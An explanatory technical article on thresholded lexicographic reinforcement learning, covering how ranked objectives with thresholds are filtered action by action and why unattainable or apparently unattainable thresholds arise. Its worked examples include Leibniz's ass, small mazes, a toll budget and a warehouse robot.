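# Unattainable Thresholds in Thresholded Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning

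## How an agent with ranked objectives and thresholds works

Thresholded lexicographic reinforcement learning trains software agents that have several goals of unequal importance. The designer ranks the goals and gives each one except the last a threshold, a level that counts as good enough. The agent works on the first goal until it reaches that goal's threshold, then on the second, and so on. A self-driving car, for instance, might first have to keep the risk of collision below a set level, then obey the traffic rules, and only then try to arrive quickly.

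### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some *state* (for the car, its own position and speed and those of the vehicles around it). It takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward*, and moves to a new state, often partly at random. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. An *episode* runs from a starting state to an end state, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards collected on the way. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the return. Because the return can vary by chance, policies are compared by their *expected* return.

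The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would need nothing else. It would simply take the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins developed in the 1980s, estimates these values from experience. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent revises its estimate:

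Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best action in the new state has a value of 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The reward plus the discounted value of that action is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 6 more than the old estimate. The agent adds half of this difference and stores 7. If it keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the estimates converge to the values of the best policy.

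### Why rank the goals instead of adding them up?

Q-learning in this form needs a single reward at each step. The usual way to combine several goals into one reward is to give each goal a weight and add them up. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, give the example of a water reservoir. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for power output and a small penalty for each period in which farmers go short of water, then trains the agent and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this search is half blind and that it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that a government should make. Combining the goals also hides the reasons for a decision. If a household robot breaks a vase, a single value function can show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With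 a separate value for each goal, the owner could see that swerving would have raised the chance of running into the family dog by half a percent, and could then dispute the estimate or the priority.

Weights are also hard to choose when the goals have no common unit. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that adding works well when every goal has a price, but point out that designers more often face a mixture such as money, time and carbon emissions. Some compromises also can't be reached with any choice of weights. Suppose an agent has only three policies to choose from, with expected returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. If the weights sum to 1, at least one of the first two policies always scores 5 or more, while the third always scores 4. A weighted sum therefore never selects the third policy,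 although neither of the others beats it on both goals. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, gives this limitation as the main reason for using thresholds.

People also have goals they don't want to trade off against each other. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, which no straightforward single reward can encode without sometimes giving the robot a reason to put a lower law ahead of a higher one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to training language models. It ranks several rewards for a model's answers on the principle that a gain on a lower one cannot make up for a loss on a higher one.

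Giving the first goal a very large weight can achieve the same effect for a finite list of policies, if the designer knows how small the differences on the first goal can be and picks the weight accordingly. This approach fails in general. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a work on planning robot movements, explains that when costs can take any real value, a single score would have to use its whole range to distinguish values of the first cost, leaving no numbers for the second.

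### Leibniz's ass

The strict form of ranking is the *lexicographic order*, which works like a dictionary. To compare two policies, look at their expected returns on the first objective. If these differ, the higher one wins. If they are equal, go on to the second objective, as a dictionary goes on to the second letter. (An *objective*, here and below, is one of the ranked quantities, each with its own reward signal. The *top objective* is the first in the ranking and the others are *secondary*.)

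Expected returns are seldom exactly equal. If one policy is better on the top objective by even a millionth, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is on the second. In practice, an agent under a strict order may therefore behave as if it had only one objective. In work on driving systems, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) criticizes both the strict order and the weighted sum as too rigid and proposes a looser kind of precedence.

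An older remedy is to stop counting gains in an objective once it reaches a threshold. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to Waltz's "hierarchical optimization criteria". Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought it into reinforcement learning in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), where they introduced it with the example of Leibniz's ass. The hungry donkey stands at an equal distance from two plates of food, and if it goes to one, a thief may take the other. It is too greedy to risk losing either plate, so it never moves and starves.

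Gábor and colleagues propose the "watchmen's compromise", in which the ass loses as few plates as possible while still eating enough to stay alive. In their model, the ass can be in the middle, at the left plate or at the right plate, and each plate is full or empty, which makes 12 states. The ass can stay, move left or move right. If it stays at a full plate, it eats the food. If it stays at an empty plate, food may reappear there. While the ass is at one plate, the other may be stolen, but while it stands in the middle it guards both. One reward signal counts food eaten and a second counts plates stolen.

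Gábor and colleagues next cap the value of food at the amount the ass needs to live. Every policy that feeds the ass enough then has the same food value, so ties become common, and the number of stolen plates can decide between tied policies. Without some such device, they note, the second criterion would be useless unless the main problem happened to have several equally good solutions. Their own experiment, a game of tic-tac-toe, did have several, because the agent tried first to win or draw and second to finish quickly, and a win is worth the same however long it takes.

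The cut-off is the *threshold*, the level of an objective above which further gains count for nothing. The smaller of the objective's value and its threshold, min(value, threshold), is the *clipped value*. Replacing values by clipped values in the dictionary rule gives the *thresholded lexicographic order*. In the notation of Tercan and Prabhu, take two policies with expected returns u = (u₁, …, u_K) and v = (v₁, …, v_K), and thresholds τ₁, …, τ_{K−1}. Find the first objective i at which the clipped values differ. Policy u ranks higher if

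min(uᵢ, τᵢ) > min(vᵢ, τᵢ)

and if all the clipped values are equal, u ranks higher when u_K > v_K. The last objective has no threshold.

Suppose the ass needs 10 units of food, and each stolen plate counts as −1. One policy yields (14, −5), meaning 14 units of food and five stolen plates, and another yields (11, −2). A strict lexicographic order ranks the first policy higher because 14 is more than 11. The thresholded order clips both food values to 10, so they tie. It then compares the second objective and ranks the second policy higher because −2 is more than −5.

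The designer has to choose the threshold of 10. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) points out that setting thresholds requires some prior knowledge of the range of values each objective can take, and *LPPG-RL* (2025) describes the repeated tuning this leads to as a drawback. A designer without that knowledge can easily set a threshold higher than the environment allows the agent to reach.

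### Choosing an action, objective by objective

The order just defined compares whole policies, but a learning agent chooses one action at a time. *Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning* (TLQ) therefore applies the same order to the Q-values in the agent's current state. Dornheim credits the version with this name to Peter Vamplew and colleagues, who published it in 2011.

The agent keeps a separate set of Q-values for each objective. The update for the top objective is ordinary Q-learning, except in variants that also clip inside the update. The update for the second objective is the same, except that it takes the maximum only over next actions that the top objective allows. Gábor and colleagues call it an error to take the maximum over all actions. The agent would then count future gains from actions that its own ranking will forbid.

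To decide what to do, the agent starts with every available action and filters the list once for each objective. In an invented example, a car is approaching a junction. The safety value is the chance of finishing the trip without a collision, and its threshold is 0.95. The traffic-rule value is the chance of finishing without a violation, and its threshold is 0.80. Progress comes last and has no threshold.

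| Action | Safety | Rules | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Change lane | 0.95 | 0.40 | 7 |
| Keep speed | 0.96 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Brake | 0.98 | 0.92 | 2 |

The agent first clips the safety values at 0.95. Accelerating stays at 0.70 and the other three actions tie at 0.95, so accelerating drops out. The three remaining actions are the *acceptable actions* for the next objective, traffic rules. After the agent clips the traffic-rule values at 0.80, keeping speed and braking tie, while changing lane drops out with 0.40. The agent then keeps its speed because that makes more progress than braking. Keeping speed doesn't have the highest value in any of the three columns. The agent gave up 0.02 of safety and 0.02 of rule-keeping, both above their thresholds, for four units of progress.

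Dornheim describes the same procedure by comparing pairs of actions. One action is superior to another if its clipped value is higher on the first objective, or if the two tie there and it is superior on the objectives that follow. The agent takes the action that is superior to every other. Dornheim gives the last objective a threshold of plus infinity, which no action can reach, so formally every TLQ agent already has one objective with an unattainable threshold. The agent maximises that objective, because clipping at infinity leaves its values unchanged.

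### When nothing passes the filter

The filtering step has been described in two similar ways. Li and Czarnecki define it as keeping the actions with the highest *clipped* value, which is also how the 1998 algorithm works. Tercan and Prabhu, summarizing that algorithm, describe it as keeping the actions whose values are *higher than a set number*. If at least one action exceeds the threshold, the two rules keep the same actions, except for those whose values exactly equal the threshold.

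If the safety threshold at the junction is raised from 0.95 to 0.99, no action reaches it. A filter that keeps the actions with the highest clipped value still works. Clipping at 0.99 leaves all four values unchanged, so the filter keeps only braking, which has the highest value at 0.98. This filter can never return an empty set, because a finite list of numbers always has a largest member. But a filter that keeps only actions with values of at least 0.99 keeps none, which leaves no actions to compare on the lower-ranked objectives.

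In classical optimisation, the traditional lexicographic method solves one problem per objective, in order of rank, and each solution becomes a constraint on the next problem. According to *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026), if one of these problems has no feasible solution, the process halts and the whole task has no solution under that ranking. A car at a junction cannot halt in this way, because doing nothing is also an action with its own chance of a collision.

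The programmer therefore has to add a *fallback rule*, which determines what the agent does when no available action meets the threshold. Alcaraz's thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives one in full. For each objective, the algorithm keeps the remaining actions whose values are at or above the threshold. If there are none, it keeps the remaining action with the highest value on that objective. *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2023) attributes a similar rule to Gábor and colleagues, in which the agent takes the action with the highest value if every action is below the threshold.

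By their definitions, Alcaraz's filter and the comparison of clipped values always keep the same actions. Both keep every action that reaches the threshold, or the best action if none does. In Alcaraz's algorithm, this fallback to the best action has its own line, which a programmer could replace, for example with one that passes the whole list down to the next objective. In the clipped version, the fallback results from taking a minimum, so a designer may adopt it without noticing that there was a decision to make. Skalse and colleagues avoid empty sets differently, by measuring each action against the best one available and allowing a small shortfall, or *slack*.

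A fallback action is not necessarily a good one. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses a related method to filter actions for recommender systems. When no action passes its threshold, the system takes the one with the best score, only so that it has something to execute. The paper still counts the empty set as a failure of the filter, even if the fallback action turns out to be good.

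Suppose food is so scarce that no policy can provide the 10 units set as the ass's threshold. The thresholded order still ranks a policy that yields 9 units above one that yields 2, however many plates it loses, so the ass eats what it can and leaves the plates to the thieves. If the ass starves on anything less than 10 units, the extra 7 do not save it, and it might as well have guarded the plates. If 10 was only a vet's target for a healthy animal, 9 units are far better than 2 and the ass was right to eat. The clipped value is the same in both cases, so it cannot settle whether an agent that can't reach its top threshold should still raise that objective as far as possible or do something else.

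## When a threshold is out of reach, and when it only looks so

Before a designer can decide what an agent should do when it cannot reach its top threshold, the agent needs some way to detect that it can't. The action filter is unreliable for this because it compares the threshold with the return the agent can expect from its current state, whereas designers usually set a threshold for the return over the whole episode. The two returns are the same at the start of an episode but can differ from the first step.

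An *unattainable threshold* is higher than the best expected return that any policy can achieve from the starting state. If the best policy gets Leibniz's ass 9 units of food, a threshold of 10 is unattainable, and no change to the learning algorithm will help. An *apparently unattainable threshold* is one that some policy can meet, even though the agent's action values fall below it. Suppose the ass can get 12 units over the episode and has already eaten 8. Only 4 units remain, so no action has a food value that reaches the threshold of 10.

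In principle, there is a simple way to test whether the top objective's threshold is out of reach. The designer trains an ordinary Q-learning agent on that objective alone and looks up the highest action value in the starting state. Once learning has converged, this is the best expected return any policy can achieve, so a threshold above it is unattainable. But it is hard to know when learning has converged, because a low value may only mean that the agent has not yet found a better policy. Tercan and Prabhu, who consider testing a list of thresholds in a similar way, warn that it is "very hard if not impossible" to tell a problem without a solution from one that is taking too long to learn.

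The second case is harder to spot, because the agent's values can be perfectly accurate and still mislead it.

### Discounting in a small maze

Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate one such failure in a maze small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, two squares below the goal, with a penalty square in between. It can go straight up through the penalty square in two moves, or around it on the right in four. The primary objective is to reach the goal, and it gives a reward only there. The secondary objective is to avoid penalties, each of which gives a reward of −5.

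Suppose the reward at the goal is 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the threshold is 10. The move that enters the goal is worth 10. The best move one step further back is worth 9, the one before that 8.1, and the one before that 7.29. At the start, going up is worth 9 and going right, onto the detour, is worth 7.29. Neither reaches the threshold, so the agent keeps only the better of the two and walks through the penalty square. Only the final move into the goal reaches the threshold, and the agent ignores its secondary objective for the whole episode.

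The threshold of 10 is unattainable in discounted return, since the best return from the start is 9. But a designer who chose 10 probably meant "reach the goal", and many policies do that. The obvious correction is to lower the threshold to 7.29, the discounted value of the detour. Going up and going right then both meet the threshold at the start, and the agent chooses the detour based on the secondary objective.

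The problem then occurs in the square beside the goal. Stepping into the goal from there is worth 10. Pushing against the outer wall leaves the agent where it is and is worth 9, because Q-learning calculates the value as if the agent would step into the goal on the next move. Both values meet the threshold and neither action incurs a penalty, so nothing in the ranking makes the agent finish. The agent can push against the wall indefinitely, and the value of doing so stays at 9.

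Removing the discount makes this worse. Every move in the maze is then worth 10, because the goal is always reachable afterwards. Every move therefore meets the threshold, and the agent can keep choosing such moves without ever reaching the goal.

Li and Czarnecki had already warned of a similar problem. They call the thresholds in TLQ *local*, and an agent that respects them in every state may still miss the threshold overall, even if some other policy would meet it from every state. In the undiscounted maze, an extreme case, a policy worth 10 exists from every square, but every action passes the filter, so the agent may collect 0. Li and Czarnecki conclude that the method suits only problems that can tolerate small local imperfections.

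Changing the reward doesn't solve the problem in this maze either. Tercan and Prabhu consider giving −1 for every move except the one that enters the goal. Without discounting, the first step of the detour is then worth −3, so the threshold must be −3 or lower to allow it. But pushing against the wall beside the goal is worth −1, so a threshold that low allows it too. They show that using slack leads to a similar problem in this maze.

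### Which tasks are affected

Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives by when they give rewards and whether they give the agent a reason to end the episode. An *endpoint objective* gives rewards only in terminal states, where the episode ends. A *path objective* gives a reward in at least one non-terminal state. On a *terminating objective*, an episode that never ends scores lower than one that does. Reaching the goal of the maze is both an endpoint and a terminating objective. Avoiding penalty squares is non-terminating, because an agent can avoid them forever by standing still.

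According to their Proposition 4.1, TLQ does not work when the thresholded objective is a terminating endpoint objective and the unthresholded objective is non-terminating. The support for this is the maze, so it is safest to conclude only that TLQ can fail on some tasks of this kind. Even in the undiscounted maze, an agent that breaks ties at random would eventually reach the goal, though it would have no incentive to get there quickly.

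The proposition may also explain why earlier experiments missed the problem. In 2011, Vamplew and his colleagues successfully tested TLQ on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark in which a submarine looks for treasure. They used no discounting, so by the argument above, the top objective gave the submarine no reason to reach any treasure. But the secondary objective was to take as few steps as possible, which gave it a reason to finish. Tercan and Prabhu believe that this choice of secondary objective hid the fault.

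A terminating secondary objective doesn't solve every problem, however. Tercan and Prabhu describe a longer maze, in which the shortest route to the goal takes ten moves and crosses four rows of penalty squares. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5, and the middle two carry a penalty of 4. Going round any row takes two extra moves. A reasonable compromise would be to go round the first and last rows and walk through the middle two.

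No single threshold produces this behaviour. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first step of a detour around the first row has a value of only 3.14, because the goal is far away. The threshold must be 3.14 or lower to allow that detour. But values rise as the agent approaches the goal, so the detours around the lower-penalty rows also meet this threshold, and the agent takes them. If the designer raises the threshold to 7.29, the agent goes round the last row and walks through the lower-penalty row before it, as intended. But its best action at the start of the maze has a value of only 3.87, which is below the threshold, so it walks straight through the high-penalty first row.

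Whether a given delay is acceptable thus depends on how far away the goal is. A threshold that suits the late states can't be reached in the early ones, and loosening it to suit the early states makes it too lax for the late ones.

### Reward already received

Q-values estimate only future returns, so the filter ignores the reward the agent has already collected and the cost it has already incurred. With a path objective, this can make an attainable threshold look out of reach, or an unattainable one look attainable. Suppose one agent must collect at least 10 units of reward and another must keep its total cost to 10 or less, a threshold of −10.

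| | Received so far | Still to come | Whole episode | Threshold | What the filter does | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting reward | 8 | 3 | 11 | 10 | Compares 3 with 10 and finds a shortfall | Threshold met |
| Limiting cost | −8 | −5 | −13 | −10 | Compares −5 with −10 and finds no problem | Threshold missed |

The first agent is on course to meet its threshold with room to spare, but it keeps trying to raise its top objective and neglects the secondary one. The second agent is about to exceed its limit, and the filter lets it choose an action that adds many units toward that limit to improve a secondary objective. If another action would have added only 2 more units, the agent could still have finished exactly on its limit.

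A fallback rule that runs whenever no action passes the filter will therefore run without cause for the first agent and never run for the second. If the rule drops the top objective, the first agent might give up on a threshold that it was 2 units from meeting.

A weighted sum of objectives avoids this problem, because past reward adds the same amount to every option and so doesn't affect which is best. With a threshold, the best action can depend on past reward. Suppose the threshold is 10 units, and one action leads to 3 more units and another to 1. If the agent has already collected 8, only the first action reaches the threshold. If it has collected 9, both do, and the agent should choose between them by the secondary objective.

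Later accounts of the experiments support this. In 2011, Vamplew and his colleagues compared TLQ with weighted sums on benchmark problems whose best possible trade-offs they already knew. According to Tercan and Prabhu's summary, TLQ did much better when no choice of weights could reach most of the good trade-offs. Weighted sums did better when rewards also arrived before the end of the episode, because TLQ could not account for rewards already received. Dornheim cites the same work for a rule of thumb that TLQ applies only to tasks of limited length in which the thresholded objectives give rewards only in terminal states.

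*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) credits a different paper with demonstrating the failure, Issabekov and Vamplew's *An Empirical Comparison of Two Common Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2012). That paper ran the two most widely used methods on test problems with known features to find out which features affected each method. According to the survey, the experiments showed that the thresholded method can fail to settle on a suitable policy if an objective with a threshold gives a reward before the episode ends. The survey's attribution deserves some weight because Vamplew is an author of the survey and of both experimental papers. All these accounts agree on the finding, though they disagree about which paper deserves credit for it.

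### Clipping during learning

The third cause is specific to the oldest version of the algorithm. Most later versions learn ordinary Q-values and clip them only when choosing an action. Gábor and colleagues clipped the values inside the update as well, so that the agent never stores a food value above what the ass needs. For a fixed policy, they calculate the value v(x) of each state x as

v(x) = min( C, R(x) + min( C, γ · Σ p(y) v(y) ) )

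C is the threshold, R(x) is the reward the policy earns in state x, and p(y) is the probability that the next state is y. The sum is the average value of the next state. The formula discounts this average, caps it at C, adds the immediate reward, and caps the total at C again.

The inner cap doesn't change the result as long as C is positive and no reward is negative. If the future alone is worth more than C, adding a nonnegative reward keeps the total above C, and the outer cap would have removed the excess anyway. Gábor and colleagues state this condition. Without it, the formula can give the wrong value. Suppose C is 10, the immediate reward is −5 and the future is worth 20. The true total is 15, which meets the threshold, but the formula caps the future at 10 and gives 5.

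The problem is worse for objectives that count costs. Suppose a trip has three moves that cost 1 each, with a limit of 10 and no discounting, so the threshold is −10. The future after the last move is worth 0, but the inner cap lowers this to −10, so the last move gets a value of −11. The move before it gets −12, and the first move gets −13. The trip costs only 3, but the formula's value at the start implies that the agent will exceed its limit of 10 by 3.

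Even when every reward is positive, random transitions can cause a second error. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 20, with no immediate reward and no discount. The action is worth 10 on average, which meets a threshold of 10. But the agent clips the better state's value to 10 before averaging, so it stores 5 for the action. If another action leads for certain to a state worth 6, the agent prefers that action, even though only the first one meets the threshold.

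The formula used by Gábor and colleagues never overestimates the true clipped value, because averaging clipped values can never give more than clipping the average. If it gives C, the policy meets the threshold from that state, but if it gives less, the policy may still meet it. They acknowledge that the approximation may lose the optimal solutions to the original problem. For an agent with a fallback rule, if values are accurate and rewards are non-negative, the filter can raise false alarms but does not miss a real shortfall, at least when it judges a fixed policy from its starting state.

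Li and Czarnecki object that learning from experience adds further bias. A Q-learning agent learns without the probabilities, so it moves its estimate towards one observed outcome at a time and clips each target separately. Suppose the action in the last example also gives an immediate reward of 4. Its true average is 14, which clips to 10. Gábor and colleagues' formula gives 4 plus 5, or 9. The learning agent gets a target of 4 half of the time and a target of 14, clipped to 10, the other half. Its estimate therefore settles around 7, which is 3 below the threshold, even though the action's true average is above it.

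Estimation errors make the problem worse, because the cap removes errors above the threshold and keeps those below it. Li and Czarnecki calculate how much error a safety objective can tolerate if a collision gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0. With a threshold of −0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula allows an underestimate of only about 0.0005 before a perfectly safe action appears to fail, and neural networks are seldom that precise. Dornheim also warns that clipped updates can produce massively biased values, especially with approximate methods.

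The remedy is to leave the clipping out of the update. Li and Czarnecki point out that its only purpose was to treat all sufficiently good actions as equal, and the agent can do that at the moment of choice. They learn each objective with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′) max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum covers only the next actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow. In the first example, the agent now stores 10 for the action that leads to 0 or 20, as it should.

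Whether 5 was wrong depends on what the threshold is for. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of individual outcomes. A logistics company that makes thousands of deliveries may care only about average fuel use, whereas a patient cares about the result of their own treatment. If 10 is the dose that cures, a treatment that delivers 0 or 20 with equal probability cures half of the patients, and an average clipped score of 5 out of 10 describes it well. But Gábor and colleagues set their threshold on the expected amount of food, so 5 is an error in their case.

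Unclipped values have a weakness too. The agent can miss a threshold even when its values correctly indicate that the threshold is attainable. Suppose the agent takes the gamble and lands in the better state. One action there is worth 20, and another is worth 10 but does better on the secondary objective. Both pass the threshold, so the agent takes the second. Its average return from the gamble is then 5, which misses the threshold. The agent had stored a value of 10 for the gamble, but that value assumed it would take the action worth 20.

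### Remembering the reward so far

Leaving out the clipping does nothing about discounting or past reward. For those, the agent has to judge the whole episode. If it has taken t steps and collected a discounted return of P, it should compare the threshold with

P + γ^t · Q(s, a)

instead of with Q(s, a) alone. The agent that has collected 8 and expects 3 more then compares 11 with 10, and the agent that has spent 8 and expects to spend 5 compares −13 with −10.

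The same formula also fixes the problem in the small maze if the threshold is set to 7.29, the discounted return of the detour. The agent collects nothing before the goal, so P stays at zero, but γ^t shrinks with every move and the remaining value the agent needs rises. It needs 7.29 before the first move, 8.1 before the second, 9 before the third and 10 before the fourth, which are the values of the moves along the detour. Beside the goal, pushing against the wall is still worth 9 but now falls short of the required 10, so the agent steps into the goal.

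Adding P at the moment of choice isn't enough. Vamplew and colleagues explain that the Q-values must also depend on the rewards so far, because those rewards affect what the agent does later and therefore what it can expect. The usual solution is to enlarge the state, so that the agent learns separate values for being in the same place with different amounts already collected. Roijers and colleagues report that Peter Geibel proposed two repairs to the thresholded method in 2006, both of which store the reward accumulated for each objective.

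Vamplew and colleagues add that with discounting the state must also include the time step, a requirement they had not found in earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning. If the agent in the maze wastes its first move by pushing against the bottom wall, it is still at the start with nothing collected, but it now needs a remaining value of 8.1. The detour is worth 7.29, which is no longer enough, so the agent must walk through the penalty square. Without the time step in its state, the agent cannot distinguish this situation from the start of the episode. Since the step count can grow without limit, Vamplew and colleagues suggest storing γ^t, which always lies between 0 and 1.

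They make an exception for tasks that give reward only at the end, because the running total stays at zero until then and the agent doesn't need to remember it. As the maze calculation shows, an agent that discounts must still keep track of the time step in these tasks. Without discounting, γ^t is always 1, so the wandering agent needs another reason to finish, such as a deadline after which the goal gives no reward. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, likewise include both time and accumulated reward in the equation from which they derive the best policy.

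### The toll budget

Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the enlarged state with a driver who crosses the country on toll roads. The driver's company reimburses tolls up to a fixed budget, so the driver gains nothing by spending less. The trip ends in one of several cities, each of which gives a different amount of pleasure. Staying within the budget is the primary objective and pleasure is the secondary one.

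The enlarged state is the current city and the money left, and each toll reduces the money left. This turns the two objectives into one ordinary reward, which the driver receives only on arrival. If the money left is zero or more, the reward is the pleasure of the final city, which must be positive. If the driver has overspent, the reward is −λ times the overspend, where λ is a constant.

Suppose the driver is in a city with two roads out. One costs 20 dollars and leads to a final city with a pleasure of 5. The other costs 50 and leads to a final city with a pleasure of 9. Let λ be 1.

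| Money left | Reward for the 20-dollar road | Reward for the 50-dollar road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 9 | 50-dollar road |
| 30 | 5 | −20 | 20-dollar road |
| 10 | −10 | −40 | 20-dollar road |

In the last row, no remaining route keeps the driver within the budget. The reward then makes the driver overspend as little as possible and ignore the pleasure of the destination, as the thresholded lexicographic order also requires. The term for overspending determines this fallback rule, so a designer who wanted a different response could change that term. With a fixed penalty for any overspend, for example, a driver who had already broken the budget would have no reason to economize.

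Tercan and Prabhu prove that this single reward ranks completed trips in the same order as the two original objectives. Using it makes the task an ordinary Q-learning problem, so the usual convergence proofs apply. But the ranking proof compares individual completed trips and doesn't cover choices where the tolls are uncertain. Suppose a road leads to the better city with a 90 per cent chance of staying within the budget and a 10 per cent chance of ending 10 dollars over it. With λ at 1, its average reward is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.1, which is higher than a certain reward of 5. The driver therefore accepts a risk to the top objective in return for more pleasure, and λ determines how much extra pleasure justifies that risk. Remembering past tolls cannot prevent this, and random outcomes are also a problem for the other forms of the method.

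The larger state also slows learning. With 50 cities and whole-dollar amounts from 0 to 100, there are 5,050 combinations of city and money left, not counting those in which the driver has overspent. If the driver also enjoys cities along the way, the state may need a second running total for pleasure. Tercan and Prabhu avoid the second total by rewarding pleasure as it occurs and subtracting a large constant at the end if the driver is over budget.

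They also point out a problem with exploration. Until the driver learns to stay within the budget, every arrival brings a negative reward, while driving on brings zero. The driver may therefore learn to avoid arriving anywhere, and never discover that a trip within the budget would earn a positive reward.

With several thresholds, the agent must also find out how many it can meet together, starting from the top of the ranking. Tercan and Prabhu suggest training on the first threshold, then on the first two, and so on until a combination fails. A binary search would need fewer rounds. Both methods require deciding in each round whether a threshold is unattainable, and a failed training run does not prove that it is.

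Tercan and Prabhu also judge whole episodes without Q-values, by training an agent that adjusts its policy directly and compares the total reward of each completed episode with the threshold. In a maze where the top objective was to reach the goal and the secondary one was to avoid penalties, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes. When they made avoiding penalties, a path objective, the top objective, 7 of 10 runs did. The thresholds were therefore within reach in the kinds of task where TLQ fails. But the agent still missed them in 9 of the 20 runs, so a failed run remains weak evidence that a threshold is unattainable.

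## Maximising the top objective outright

One way to handle an unattainable threshold is for the agent to keep raising its top objective for as long as the threshold is unmet. The agent doesn't need to know whether the threshold is attainable, which is hard to tell. If no policy can meet it, the agent ends up with the best achievable value of that objective. This needs no extra rule, because the thresholded lexicographic order already ranks policies this way.

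Thresholded lexicographic ordering compares policies by their clipped values, min(value, threshold). If the top objective's threshold is higher than every achievable value, clipping has no effect on that objective. The policy with the highest value on the top objective then ranks first, however small the difference, and the secondary objectives decide only between exact ties. For the top objective, this is the strict lexicographic order that thresholds were meant to relax.

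A designer might think it more moderate to lower the threshold to the best achievable value, M. In fact this selects the same policies. For every achievable value u:

min(u, M) = u, because u is at most M

min(u, τ) = u for any threshold τ above M, because u is then below τ

Both thresholds give each policy the same clipped value, so they rank policies identically. The two proposals differ only when the threshold is below M. A designer may set it there deliberately to leave a margin, or accidentally by underestimating M. Overestimating M does not change the ranking.

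### Three policies

Suppose a warehouse robot has three possible policies. The top objective is a safety score, and the secondary objective is the number of parcels the robot delivers in a day. Policy A leaves the robot on its charger and has values (8, 0). Policy B has values (7.9, 100), and policy C has values (5, 120).

| Threshold | Clipped safety of A | Clipped safety of B | Clipped safety of C | Selected policy |
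|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7.9 | 5 | A |
| 8 | 8 | 7.9 | 5 | A |
| 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 5 | B |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | C |

With a threshold of 7.9, A and B tie on safety and the robot delivers 100 parcels. With a threshold of 8, it gains 0.1 on safety and delivers none. Any threshold above 7.9 selects A and so loses all 100 deliveries. This includes every unattainable threshold, but also attainable ones such as 7.91. Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 or to 1,000 doesn't change the robot's behaviour, so the designer gets no sign that the threshold has become unattainable.

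The jump is less abrupt if the robot may choose between policies at random. If it tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B, it averages 7.95 on safety and 50 parcels, which is the best it can do with a threshold of 7.95. Between 7.9 and 8, each extra 0.01 of safety means 10 fewer parcels. At thresholds of 8 and above, the robot always uses A. An agent that always takes the best action in each state can't mix policies like this, so it switches abruptly from B to A.

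Errors in the learned values can also change which policy the robot chooses. If training overestimates the safety of B by 0.2, B's estimated safety is 8.1, and the robot chooses it over A even with a threshold of 10. When the gap between two policies is smaller than the error in their learned values, whether the robot delivers 100 parcels or none depends on chance.

### The case for strict priority

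The best argument for maximising the top objective comes from safety. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one objective while keeping another within a limit that the designer has to choose. Suppose the limit is 5 collisions per 10,000 trips. If the safest possible policy causes 1, an agent that only has to respect the limit may cause four extra collisions to arrive sooner. If the safest possible policy causes 8, no policy respects the limit, and the problem has no solution. An agent that minimises collisions first would cause 1 in the first case and 8 in the second, and the designer wouldn't need to know either number beforehand.

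Skalse and colleagues make this argument for their lexicographic algorithms, which they prove converge to the right policy under certain conditions. They describe a designer who wants a policy that is as safe as possible but doesn't know how much safety the environment allows. A thresholded agent can serve the same designer if its threshold is deliberately set out of reach, such as at zero collisions, so that it tries to be as safe as possible. The argument applies only to the final policy, since Skalse and colleagues don't guarantee safety during training.

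In experiments from 2022, they compared three lexicographic algorithms, which minimised a safety cost first and maximised reward second, with three constrained methods. In one task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and incurred a cost when the cart left a safe region. Two of the lexicographic algorithms reduced the cost more aggressively than the other safe methods, but earned less reward.

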